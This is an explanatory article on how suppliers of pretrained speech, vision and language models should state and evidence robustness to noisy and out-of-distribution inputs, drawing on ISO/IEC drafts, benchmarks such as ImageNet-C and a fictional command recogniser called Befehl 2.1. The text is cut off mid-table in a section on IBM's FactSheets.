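# What suppliers of pretrained models should declare about robustness to noisy and out-of-distribution inputs

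## What a buyer needs to know about a model someone else trained

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that one organisation has trained and supplies to others, who use it as it is or adapt it. The supplier is the organisation that trained the model or sells it on. The buyer is the organisation that chooses the model and uses it or builds it into a product, even if the supplier charges nothing. Robustness is the model's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or operating conditions change, for example when a microphone picks up traffic or customers speak a dialect that the supplier never recorded. A buyer that took no part in the training has to start from the supplier's declaration, which is a written statement of what the model can withstand, the tests that support that claim, and the claim's limits.

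Supplier and buyer each have only part of the information needed to judge whether a model suits the buyer's use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training data, safety problems during development and internal test results among the information that developers have and outsiders lack. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a company that builds on another's model has limited access to it and cannot examine it as it would its own. Even specialists can lack this information. In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025) tested published speech models on Bavarian but could not inspect the training data. They had to infer from metadata and the models' poor Bavarian transcripts that the data included little or no dialect.

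The buyer knows conditions that the supplier has probably never tested. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) compared speech recognisers for a voice assistant at the British bank NatWest. They knew of no public test set of spoken financial questions labelled by British accent, so they recorded 90 people asking such questions and ran other companies' models on the recordings. Suppliers sometimes acknowledge that their models may fall short in a buyer's conditions. The chipmaker NVIDIA says two of its speech models are strongly robust to noise in clinics, but advises customers to collect audio and train further if accuracy falls short "in your specific room".

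A finished system's intended purpose is the use, users and conditions its documents say it is meant for. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines the term in very similar words, and defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. On that definition, a supplier who does not know the purpose cannot state the finished product's performance, however careful its own tests. The buyer may well be the product's "provider" under the Act, with legal duties of its own.

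### Four properties behind one word

Suppliers tend to use "robust" for several abilities at once, so a buyer needs to consider each ability separately. OpenAI credits its speech recogniser Whisper with "improved robustness to accents, background noise and technical language". The overview of NVIDIA's *Parakeet TDT 0.6B*, a family of speech recognisers, mentions "robustness to noise and accents".

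A model tolerates noise if it still gives the right answer when an unwanted disturbance has altered the input. The disturbance does not change the right answer. For example, a spoken word is still the same word when a door slams behind the speaker. Blur, typing errors and sensor faults are also noise.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differs from noisy data in that it comes from outside the domain for which the supplier designed the model, or contains inputs in different proportions from the supplier's data. Such a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. For example, a Scottish accent may be OOD for a model trained on London speech, and no noise filter will remove it. Test designers increasingly distinguish between noise and distribution shift. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice systems, has separate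 categories for accents and background audio, and Haq and colleagues recorded their speakers in quiet surroundings and added noise afterwards.

Robustness to noise and robustness to other out-of-distribution inputs need to be considered separately because an improvement in one can come with a loss in the other. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, trained 40 networks of different types and sizes to recognise one-second English commands, first on clean recordings and then on recordings with added vehicle sounds, explosions and gunshots. Noise training lowered the best error rate on noisy commands from 13.2% to 4.8%, but the best error rate on commands from Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection with other speakers, rose from 2.8% to 5.4%. The best network may differ between the two kinds of training, but the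 averages over all 40 also worsened on Common Voice. The conflict is avoidable, since networks that took their input from HuBERT, a large pretrained speech model, had best error rates of 5.3% in noise and 2.0% on Common Voice after noise training. A buyer who had seen only the noise result for the networks without HuBERT would have drawn the wrong conclusion about new speakers.

OOD detection is the ability to flag an unfamiliar input, which is different from answering it correctly. A model may transcribe an unfamiliar accent well without flagging it, or flag it every time and still get the words wrong. The flag is useful in many products because the system can then ask the user to repeat or hand over to a person. In the NatWest tests, some recognisers turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", and the assistant then confidently reported a customer's spending over the wrong number of days. With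 other garbled questions, the assistant abstained, which at least let the customer try again. Those abstentions came from the language model behind the recogniser, not from a dedicated detector.

A good result on accidental noise is no evidence that a model resists deliberate attack, in which somebody crafts inputs to make it fail.

### Inside and outside the domain

The clearest published account of the difference between noise and distribution shift is in ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It starts from the idea of a domain, which is a region of the space of possible inputs that the developer defines by meaningful criteria. ISO still listed the standard as a draft in June 2026, so the text may change.

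In-domain robustness is how well performance holds under difficult conditions that belong to the intended domain. ISO's example is a speech recogniser for German as people speak it in Germany. In-domain difficulties include distant background voices, hiss from a cheap microphone, a corrupted audio file, and rare words such as technical terms borrowed from English. Austrian German is outside the domain because its vocabulary and pronunciation differ. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speech lets users see what would happen if they used it in Austria, though the draft points out that this does not make it a product for Austria.

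ISO's last example is easy to overlook because no individual input is unfamiliar. Suppose a recogniser is intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers but is used at a site where 80% of speakers are men. If it were right 95% of the time for women and 85% for men (invented figures), the supplier would truthfully report 90%, but its accuracy at the site would be 87%. A detector that examines one input at a time would find nothing to flag. To work out the 87% in advance, a buyer would need the separate figures for men and women.

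In real tests, models with similar average error rates can differ by more than that for one group of speakers. In the NatWest tests, Qwen3-ASR, working through audio in one-second chunks, had a word error rate of 15.2%, and a model from the company Cohere had 15.3%. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. For Scottish speakers, the rate was 22.2% for Qwen3-ASR and 14.8% for the Cohere model.

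The draft discusses robustness to distribution shift under in-domain assessment, but lists a changed mix of speakers among its OOD examples. This inconsistency matters less to a buyer than the fact that "outside the domain" depends on whose domain is meant. In ISO's example, Austrian German is outside the supplier's domain, but it is within the intended purpose of a company that sells in Vienna. The buyer therefore has to compare the domain the supplier designed for with the one where its own product will be used, and needs OOD evidence wherever the second extends beyond the first.

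How much this reduces accuracy in German depends on the variety and the task. In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognisers on children's stories from Bavarian public radio. Whisper large-v3, the best recogniser they tried, had a word error rate of 9% on Standard German and 31% on the dialects of Bavaria. Speakers and stories differed between the two sets, and some of the "errors" were acceptable alternative wordings. The voice-assistant experiment by Blaschke, Winkler and Plank is better controlled because one person read the same commands in Standard German and in Bavarian under the same recording conditions. A classifier built on Whisper large-v3 identified the purpose of 82.7% of the Standard German commands and 72.5% of the Bavarian ones. Neither result transfers directly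 to Austrian German in ISO's sense, which may be much closer to the standard language than a broad dialect is.

### A fictional recogniser

Befehl 2.1 (the German word means "command"), a fictional spoken-command recogniser, illustrates these distinctions. It takes a short audio clip and returns one of 20 German commands, such as *Licht aus* ("light off") or *Kopfteil hoch* ("head section up"), or "unknown". Its supplier designed it for German as adults speak it in Germany and trained it on recordings of equal numbers of men and women, mostly in quiet rooms.

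The buyer, also fictional, makes adjustable hospital beds and wants patients in Germany and Austria to control them by voice. This use presents four kinds of difficulty, which no single percentage could cover. Ward noise, such as a monitor alarm or a neighbour's television, is an in-domain difficulty. A patient from Graz is out of domain for the supplier, though not for the buyer. A ward with mostly male patients changes the mix of speakers. Befehl 2.1 should answer "unknown" when a visitor chats beside the bed, which is a detection problem.

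### What a robustness claim has to contain

A robustness claim is a statement that a named model version keeps a stated level of performance under stated conditions. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies to establish what a robustness audit should cover, and they hold that an auditor can weigh evidence only once such a claim has been made. In their example, an image classifier must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated severity. Results for that noise would not establish how accurate the classifier is on foggy images.

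For Befehl 2.1 the parts of a claim might look like this:

| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model, in which configuration | Befehl 2.1, unmodified, processing audio live |
| Behaviour | What counts as success | Returns the command that the speaker gave |
| Conditions | Speakers, surroundings, equipment | Adults from Germany whose voices were not in the training data, one metre from the microphone, ward noise 10 decibels below the speech |
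| Acceptance criterion | The result that the model must reach | At least 95% of commands correct |

When a supplier states a model's version, it has to include how the model runs. In the NatWest tests, Qwen3-ASR had a word error rate of 11.4% for Scottish speakers when it processed whole recordings, about half its rate on one-second chunks. If a claim names only "Qwen3-ASR", the buyer can't tell which of these two setups they are getting.

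Suppliers should say which behaviour they measured, because different measures of success can give different results. With another voice talking over the customer, the chunked version of Qwen3-ASR had a word error rate of 49.8%, the worst in the comparison, yet the assistant still took exactly the right action for 67% of the questions. Most of the errors were in filler words, and the transcripts kept the financial keywords. The need to state the test conditions is even plainer. Across all the models that Haq and colleagues tested, the average word error rate rose from 6.0% on clean recordings to 28.6% when they simulated the combined effects of a device, its audio compression and a distant speaker.

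The acceptance criterion is arguably the easiest part to get subtly wrong. A supplier could promise only a small drop in performance between reference conditions and changed ones. In Blaschke and colleagues' single-speaker experiment, the small speech model mHuBERT lost only 6.1 percentage points between Standard German and Bavarian, against 10.2 for Whisper large-v3. But mHuBERT was right only 59.7% of the time on Standard German, and barely more than half the time on Bavarian. The bed maker's criterion should therefore include a minimum performance level as well as any limit on the drop. How to set that number is a question of test method.

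Unlike such a claim, "the model is robust" gives a buyer nothing to check. Suppose the bed maker tries Befehl 2.1 in a ward that meets the stated conditions and finds 80% of commands correct over a large sample. The claim in the table has then clearly failed. If the supplier had written only "robust to noise", it could reply that the ward was unusually loud, or that 80% is a robust result, and no measurement would prove it wrong. In the model card for one of its speech recognisers, NVIDIA describes the training data as "noise robust", but a buyer can't tell from that how the model behaves.

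### Four views on where the evidence should come from

Most people who work on the problem would probably accept that a claim needs these parts, but they disagree about who should produce the evidence and how much of it the supplier should provide. One view is that suppliers should fill in a standard declaration, so that buyers can compare models and rely on what they read. Another is that buyers should ask only for what they need to build and assess the finished system, because disclosure is burdensome and much of it would go unused. A third is that buyers should run their own tests, since only they have the inputs that matter. A fourth is that an independent party should do the checking, because the supplier has an interest in a good result and the buyer often lacks the access or the skill.

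Much of the disagreement depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether suppliers' documents contain results that a buyer can use. If they mostly offer phrases like those quoted above, a standard form could improve them a great deal, and buyers who rely on existing documents have very little evidence. The second is whether a published result, even an honest and complete one, holds on the buyer's data. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) suggests that it may not. Every open-source recogniser in its comparison did substantially worse on 57 Nepali speakers than the figure on its supplier's model card for a standard set of English recordings. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of accent, because the recordings and the scoring also differed. A buyer who reads a model card has much the same problem, because the buyer's customers will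 sound different from the speakers in the supplier's test recordings.

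## How robustness to noisy and unfamiliar inputs is measured

To measure robustness, a tester usually compares a model's performance under reference conditions with its performance under changed conditions, measured in the same way. The difference is the performance drop. The same model can have a small drop or a large one depending on several choices the tester makes beforehand, so a buyer comparing two suppliers' figures needs to know what each supplier chose.

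ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are writing a series on how to assess the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), sorts the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on a dataset, formal methods prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement. The second part (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods. The third part, a draft, covers statistical methods and defines in-domain and OOD robustness. ISO gives 28 April 2026 as the closing date for voting on the draft.

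### The performance-drop method

The ISO draft requires an organisation to document the model's intended domain and the attributes that define it, and to say whether a test measures in-domain or OOD robustness. For an OOD test, the organisation must also name the other domain, such as Austrian German, or give criteria for what counts as atypical. The 2021 ISO/IEC report warns that robustness to inputs "dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is too vague a goal, since a network could meet it or fail it completely depending on which inputs the tester picks.

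The next task is to list the disturbances, with their type, variability and intensity. ISO describes two ways to do this. A tester can start from the domain, for example by listing the people, machines and microphones in a hospital ward and asking how each could affect a recording. The tester can also start from failures in field data, which may reveal disturbances that nobody thought of. The supplier of Befehl 2.1, the fictional command recogniser, could draw up the first kind of list at a desk, but it would need recordings from wards for the second, and the bed maker is more likely to have those.

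The tester then needs data, and ISO distinguishes three types:

| Type of data | What it contains | Example for Befehl 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Common dataset | One collection of ordinary inputs, which the tester can alter automatically | Quiet clips, into which the tester mixes a recorded alarm |
| Instance-level contrastive data | Pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition under test | The same person giving the same command with the television off and on |
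| Set-level contrastive data | Two separate collections, possibly of different sizes and from different sources | Clips from Germany and clips from Austria |

Mixing an alarm into a quiet clip is easy, but the mixed clip will not reproduce the way people raise their voices in noisy rooms. Real pairs are slow to collect. With two separate collections, the tester can rarely be sure what caused a drop in performance. If the Austrian speakers were also older or had worse microphones, the figure for "Austrian German" includes those effects too. ISO requires the condition under test to be the main difference between the two collections, but the tester has to judge whether it is.

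Before running the test, the tester sets a threshold for the largest acceptable drop. ISO requires the organisation to base it on the task, the domain, the specific use and existing knowledge, and to justify the choice in writing. The order matters because a supplier that has already seen a drop of 12 points can usually find a reason to accept 15. The draft lets developers postpone setting the threshold until they have evaluated the model's baseline performance, which seems reasonable as long as they have not yet looked at the disturbed data.

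Industrial practice is sometimes looser. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. The engineer starts with a maximum tolerable deviation at a given intensity of disturbance. If the model exceeds this limit by a wide margin, the engineer reports the failure and stops. If it exceeds the limit narrowly, the engineer can reduce the intensity until the model passes. This is a good way to find how much noise a model can tolerate, but it replaces the original claim with a weaker one. If Befehl 2.1 failed with ward noise 10 decibels below the speech and passed at 15 decibels below, a buyer would need to see both results. The programme's partners applied the procedure to tasks such as weld inspection and demand forecasting, but the detailed results are confidential.

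ISO asks testers to measure the drop from each disturbance separately, wherever possible, and then from meaningful combinations. Combinations need their own test because the separate drops do not simply add up. An alarm might lower Befehl 2.1's score by three points and a distant microphone by four, yet the two together could lower it by 15, because the distant voice is now fainter than the alarm. Buyers also need the separate figures, because they cannot tell from the combined figure alone whether to move the microphone or silence the alarm.

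The result applies to the model as the supplier ran it. ISO advises a further statistical check when adapting a network to particular hardware changes its numerical precision. The bed maker would need to ask about this if it planned to compress Befehl 2.1 to run on a small chip inside the bed.

### How certain a measured drop is

Suppose the supplier tests Befehl 2.1 on 2,000 quiet clips from Germany and 200 clips from Austria, with a different speaker in every clip. The model gets 95% of the German clips right and 80% of the Austrian ones, a drop of 15 percentage points. Another 200 Austrians would have produced a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the supplier repeated the test many times and calculated a range each time, 95% of the ranges would contain the true drop.

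For two separate sets of clips, the calculation starts from the standard error of the drop:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clips. The supplier's figures give a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/2,000 + 0.80 × 0.20/200), or about 2.9 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured drop, from about 9 to about 21 points.

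If the limit was 10 points, the supplier has not shown that Befehl 2.1 meets it, but the model might, because the data are compatible with a true drop of 9.5 points. Under the draft's rule, a model counts as robust if the measured drop is below the threshold, so Befehl 2.1 would fail. The same rule would pass a model with a measured drop of 9 points on equally many clips, although the interval around that drop would reach almost 14 points. The 2021 ISO/IEC report is better on this point because it calls for an appropriate statistical test before anyone decides whether a model is robust enough.

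The supplier should choose that test in advance too, because two honest analysts could reach different verdicts from the same 200 clips. An analyst who only wants to know whether the drop exceeds the limit can use a one-sided test, which puts all of the 5% risk of error on one side. The lower bound is then 10.3 points, and the analyst would conclude that Befehl 2.1 broke the limit.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set. Even with unlimited German clips, the interval would narrow only from ±5.6 points to ±5.5. A supplier that advertises a test on "2,200 clips" therefore gives readers little idea of how precisely it measured the drop.

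The formula also assumes that the clips are independent, which is false if a few people recorded many clips each. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clips per speaker and ρ is the correlation between results for the same speaker. If ten Austrians had recorded 20 clips each and ρ were 0.1 (an invented value), the Austrian part of the variance would almost triple. The interval would then run from about 5.5 to 24.5 points. Suppliers should therefore state the number of speakers as well as the number of clips.

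A test that uses the same clips with and without noise needs a different calculation. Suppose the supplier takes 500 quiet clips, mixes ward noise into each and gets these results:

| | Correct with noise | Wrong with noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct in quiet** | 445 | 30 |
| **Wrong in quiet** | 5 | 20 |

Accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. The formula for separate sets would give an interval of about 1.7 to 8.3 points, but it treats the noisy clips as if other people had recorded them. In reality, a speaker who mumbles is hard to understand in both conditions, and such clips have no effect on the drop. The whole drop comes from the 35 clips whose result changed. The paired standard error uses only those changes and the total:

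SE = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

Suppose the model got b = 30 clips wrong only with noise and c = 5 wrong only without it, out of n = 500. The standard error is then about 1.2 points, and the interval runs from 2.7 to 7.3 points. If the limit was 8 points, the paired analysis shows that the model met it, while the unpaired analysis does not settle whether it did. A buyer who receives only the two percentages cannot do the paired calculation, so the supplier has to publish b and c or the result for every clip.

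A confidence interval is harder to calculate for word error rate because the rate is not a simple share of clips. A tester can draw speakers at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculate the drop in performance, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

### Tests that each input passes or fails

A tester can also check inputs one by one instead of comparing two averages. The tester makes a change that should affect the output in a known way, then counts how often the output differs from what was expected. In ISO's examples for text, swapping neighbouring characters or adding a random web address to a social media post should not change the answer, and adding a positive phrase to a review should not noticeably reduce a model's confidence that the review is positive. The organisation again sets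 the threshold beforehand, this time as a maximum failure rate.

A test that checks only whether the output stays the same when the input is altered does not require the right answer, so it suits a buyer with thousands of recordings and nobody to label them. However, a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer each time. For example, Befehl 2.1 would pass if it transcribed a patient's *Licht aus* ("light off") as *Licht an* ("light on") both in quiet and in noise.

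The failure rate and the performance drop can differ considerably for the same model. In the test on 500 clips, noise changed at least 35 answers (7%), but accuracy fell by only 5 points because five of the changes happened to correct wrong answers. A supplier that reports "95% stable under noise" is therefore making a different claim from one that reports "a drop of 5 points".

### ImageNet-C and relative scores

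ImageNet-C has been a standard noise test for vision models since 2019, when *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it. It is built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection for testing whether a model can name the main object in a picture. Algorithms apply 15 kinds of corruption to each photograph, including several types of noise and blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption is applied at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of each photograph.

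Developers are not supposed to train networks on these corruptions, because the networks would then do better on the test than on other kinds of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for checking progress during development, and they asked researchers to state clearly whether they had trained on the test corruptions. A buyer should ask the supplier whether the model was trained on them.

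The main score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For a model f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

where E(f, c, s) is the share of images that the model gets wrong at severity s, and AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 that serves as the baseline. The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by the baseline because corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

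The division makes corruptions comparable but hides how often the model is wrong. The paper gives AlexNet's average error for each corruption, which makes it possible to work backwards. These are approximate results for ResNet-50, a widely used later classifier:

| Corruption | ResNet-50's corruption error | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 88.6% | 71% |
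| JPEG compression | 77 | 60.7% | 47% |
| Elastic distortion | 85 | 64.6% | 55% |
| Brightness | 57 | 56.5% | 32% |

ResNet-50 has almost the same score on Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, yet it was wrong on 71% of the noisy images and 47% of the compressed ones. Its score is worst of the four on elastic distortion, although Gaussian noise caused far more errors. Very few buyers could guess from ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 that its average error over all 15 corruptions is about 61%, compared with 23.9% on clean images.

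Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative mCE, which uses the increase in error over clean images instead of the error itself. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet, even though it made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on all 15 corruptions. Its error on clean images was so much lower than AlexNet's that its relative increase was slightly larger on average. A supplier could truthfully call ResNet-50 more or less robust than AlexNet, depending on which score it quoted.

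The mCE also gives snow and pixelation equal weight, but a company with outdoor cameras in Norway will encounter far more snow. It needs the 15 separate results, preferably as plain error rates. Separate results also show when a change reduces errors on some corruptions but increases them on others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a denoising filter to images before giving them to ResNet-50, the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspected that the filter had removed fine detail, so that losses on the other images outweighed any gains on noisy ones.

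A second benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests stability. Each sequence contains more than 30 frames, with very slight changes from one frame to the next, and the score depends on how often the model changes its answer. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its top answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the image gradually changed size. Later benchmarks have tried to make the damage to images more realistic. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the three-dimensional geometry of a scene to place fog and focus blur.

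### Noise tests of recent models

Tests on language models use the same basic design with different disturbances. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models with up to about 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. A program imitated typing errors on each language's keyboard by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adding or dropping a letter, or swapping two letters typed with different hands. In English, people judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences with these errors natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 when the errors were generated without considering the keyboard layout.

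The effect of typos depended heavily on the task. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score on a reading-comprehension test fell from just over 50 to about 45. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it hardly changed. On mathematical word problems, it fell from around 40 to around 27, but only with seven typos for every ten words, far more than in ordinary typing. Larger models generally scored higher, but they also lost accuracy. All these models are much smaller than the best ones of late 2026, so the figures are more useful for comparing tasks than for predicting how much accuracy a current model would lose.

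Zhao and colleagues found that models coped better with the realistic typos than with random ones, possibly because similar mistakes appeared in their training data. A supplier that tests with random letter swaps may therefore overstate the drop in performance. The program may also understate the drop, because it never alters numbers, whether written as digits or words. This is sensible for a benchmark, since a changed number could change the right answer, but it excludes the kind of mistake that did most to mislead the NatWest assistant, when "60" became "six".

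Text can also pick up errors when a company scans it from paper. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the page image into text, and many companies then use a language model to extract fields such as the date or the total. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) tested five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 494 forms and receipts. Each model received the same documents as clean text and as the output of three OCR programs. One score measured whether the model had found each field, and two others measured how accurately it had reproduced the value. The distinction matters because a model can find the total on a receipt and still copy out a corrupted number.

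The ranking of the models depended on which text they received. Anvari made 27 comparisons, one for each combination of document collection, OCR program and measure. In 10 of them, the best model on clean text was not the best on OCR text, so a buyer who relied on the clean results would have picked the wrong model. Besides misread characters, the loss of page layout could also have changed the ranking. The models received plain text in whatever order the OCR program produced it, without the positions of the words on the page. A product that keeps the layout might produce a different ranking.

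Researchers sometimes correct noisy text before testing models on it. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose main comparison uses OCR text corrected by OpenAI's o1 model. With the raw text, text-only models lost more than 14 points and fell behind the best image-only model. The correction makes the comparison between the two kinds of model fairer, but a library that plans to use raw OCR text needs the raw-text results.

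Suppliers can also choose whether to report a drop in performance in absolute or relative terms. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026), TrOCR, a vision model that reads text directly from the page, had a character error rate of 0.82% on colour images and 1.46% on another type of image. It would be correct to call this either a loss of about 0.6 percentage points or an increase in errors of nearly 80%. The study also compared TrOCR with a general vision-language model from the Qwen family, which made fewer errors overall. It reports results by image type and line length, each with a 95% interval. Both models did worse on short lines, so a buyer with many one-word labels to read would be wise to check the short-line results as well as the average.

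The speech tests by Haq and colleagues and by Baranger and Maison added noise to clean recordings, as in the alarm example. A paired analysis is appropriate because the noisy and clean results come from the same speakers saying the same words. Their comparisons between accents or between collections of speakers involve different people, so those results cannot be paired in this way.

### How well a model detects unfamiliar inputs

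Accuracy on commands does not show whether Befehl 2.1 will ignore a visitor's conversation, so the supplier has to test OOD detection separately. ISO notes that detection may be the right thing to assess when a system responds to problems by handing control to a person. The draft specifies no measure for detection, but researchers commonly use two.

A detector usually scores how unfamiliar each input appears, and the product flags every input that scores above a cut-off. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the detector's performance across all possible cut-offs. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted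 as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

But a product runs at only one cut-off, and two detectors with the same AUROC can make very different numbers of mistakes at that cut-off. The other measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, often written FPR95. The tester sets the cut-off so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then reports the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags.

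Confusingly, many researchers use the same name for the reverse. They set the cut-off so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through. Suppose a bed hears 40 commands and 400 snippets of conversation in a day, and the supplier declares an FPR95 of 20%:

| Meaning of "FPR95 = 20%" | Commands refused | Snippets treated as commands |
|---|---|---|
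| Catches 95% of conversation, wrongly flags 20% of commands | 8 of 40 | 20 of 400 |
| Accepts 95% of commands, lets through 20% of conversation | 2 of 40 | 80 of 400 |

Most patients would probably rather repeat eight commands than lie in a bed that might respond to conversation 80 times a day. The supplier has to say which definition it used. The buyer has to supply the numbers of commands and snippets, because neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are in use.

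Both measures depend on which unfamiliar inputs the test includes. A command is easy to distinguish from the sound of a passing lorry, but much harder to distinguish from a visitor's remark about the light. A high AUROC means little unless the supplier describes the inputs the detector had to reject.

### What a guarantee covers

Formal methods can cover inputs that nobody has tested, unlike the methods described so far, by proving that no change within a defined range will alter the model's answer. According to ISO/IEC, the tester writes a mathematical model of the network, states the requirement precisely and runs a tool such as a solver. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

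Most such proofs are local, meaning they concern one test input and its surroundings. In the example from ISO/IEC, a classifier has correctly recognised a car in a photograph, and the proof must show that it will still do so if the image is rotated by up to 5 degrees. Such a proof covers every angle in that range, which sampling cannot do, but it holds only for that photograph. If a supplier proves the property for 430 of 500 test photographs, it can estimate that the property could be proved for roughly 86% of similar ones. This estimate has its own statistical interval, and the guarantee still applies only to the 430 photographs.

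A global property holds for every possible input. Developers can define one sensibly when each input has a clear meaning, as in ISO/IEC's example of aircraft collision avoidance systems. This is much harder for speech, since a single value in a sound wave has no meaning on its own.

For Befehl 2.1, a supplier might prove that the answer to a given clip stays the same if no value in the recording changes by more than 0.1% of the full range. This would cover a very faint hiss but not a patient from Graz saying the same command, because that recording differs from the test clip by far more than 0.1% almost everywhere. The proof also does not show that the answer is right. If Befehl 2.1 gave the wrong answer to the original clip, the supplier has proved that it will give the same wrong answer after any change that small, so only clips that the model also gets right should count in its favour.

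Statistical guarantees are weaker but easier to obtain. The tester draws many random disturbances from a defined range and estimates the probability that one of them changes the model's answer. ISO has the tester compare this estimate with a critical probability set in advance. If 3,000 random samples of hiss leave the model's answer for an audio clip unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such samples would change it. That figure applies only to the kind of hiss sampled, so a different disturbance, such as a neighbour's television, needs a separate test.

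Formal methods become harder to use as networks grow. ISO/IEC acknowledges this but considers them applicable to all types of neural network, while Awadid and Robert warn that they may not be feasible for some complex models. Better tools could settle that disagreement, but evidence about Austrian speakers would still have to come from recordings of them, not from a proof about small changes to German recordings.

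## The case for a standard declaration written by the supplier

The supplier already has the model, its training data and the results of internal tests, so it can usually test robustness with less effort than a buyer can. If the supplier of Befehl 2.1 tests it once on Austrian speakers and publishes the result, both the bed maker and a company that makes voice-controlled lifts can use that result. Otherwise each company has to run its own test, either with speakers it recruits or with public recordings that the supplier may have trained on.

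Declarations are more useful when every supplier has to answer the same questions. When suppliers choose what to report, a buyer who finds nothing about background noise cannot tell whether the supplier never tested for it or left out a poor result. If the declaration includes a question about background noise, a blank answer at least gives the buyer a reason to ask about it.

In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) expect declarations to help prevent a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. These buyers will pay only an average price, so sellers of good products lose out and may leave the market. A speech company gains little from spending heavily on dialect recordings if all its competitors can call their models "robust" too.

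### How declarations work for other products

In many industries, manufacturers issue a supplier's declaration of conformity, a written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, calls this by far the most common way of assessing the conformity of products entering the world market. The manufacturer can test the product itself or pay a laboratory to do it. For example, carmakers certify on a permanently attached label that their vehicles meet US federal safety standards, according to *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

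ISO/IEC 17050, *Conformity assessment — Supplier's declaration of conformity* (2004), sets out the general rules. As Merkel summarises them, the declaration must let a reader identify the issuer, the product, the requirements it meets and the person who signed. The supplier also needs a procedure for checking that the declaration still holds after a change, which for Befehl would mean after every model update. The supplier may cite an outside laboratory's tests but remains fully responsible for the declaration.

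In the second part of the standard, ISO/IEC requires suppliers to keep supporting documents that a reader can trace from the declaration, and suggests that buyers will accept declarations more readily if these documents are available on request. ISO/IEC also tells suppliers not to use the term "self-certification", because certification implies that an independent body made the decision.

A supplier's declaration is not enough for every product. According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), declarations generally suit products whose failure would do little harm, or markets with suitable penalties or ways to remove bad products. Cars, for example, are dangerous, but manufacturers can recall them. A supplier can switch off a faulty speech recogniser that runs on its own servers, but it has no reliable way to recall a model that customers have downloaded.

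### IBM's FactSheets

Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed supplier declarations for AI in 2018 and published a revised version in 2019. Their FactSheet describes an AI service, a function that customers call over the internet and that may combine several models. In it, the supplier answers questions about the service's purpose, performance, safety and security, and about the history of its data and models. They proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first.

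In the earlier version, Arnold and colleagues completed FactSheets for two fictional services. One is a fingerprint checker for a company that makes locks for call centres. The questions most relevant to distribution shift and unsuitable uses are these:

| Question | Fictional supplier's answer |
|---|---|
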